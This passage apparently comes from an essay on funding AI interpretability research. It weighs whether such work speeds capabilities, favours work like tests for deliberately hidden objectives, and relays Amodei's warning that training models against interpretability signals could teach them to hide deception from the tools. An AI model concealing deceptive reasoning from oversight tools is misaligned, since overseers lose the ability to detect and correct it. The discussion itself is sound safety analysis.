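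One reply is that the size of each effect matters. Suppose powerful AI would arrive in 5 years and adequate interpretability in 8. If a research programme brings interpretability forward by 4 years and powerful AI by 6 months, interpretability arrives first, in 4 years, and powerful AI in 4.5. A programme that brings interpretability forward by only 1 year and powerful AI by 18 months would instead widen the gap from 3 years to 3.5. The objection is therefore strongest against work that improves performance without making dangerous behaviour much easier to find.

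The objection also conflicts with premise 3. If understanding models greatly improved their capabilities, developers would have a strong reason to pay for that research, and it would not stay neglected for long. A donor can avoid much of this problem by funding work with little commercial value, such as tests of whether an inspection method can find a deliberately hidden objective. Developers have the least reason to fund such work, and it is less likely to help them build stronger models.

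Developers can also ruin a safety method by the way they use it. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that engineers keep out of training so that they can judge a model fairly. He warns against training production models directly on what interpretability tools detect, because the tools would then stop being an independent check. If a developer trained a model until a feature associated with deception stopped appearing, the model might have become honest, or it might have learned to represent deception in a form that the tools miss.
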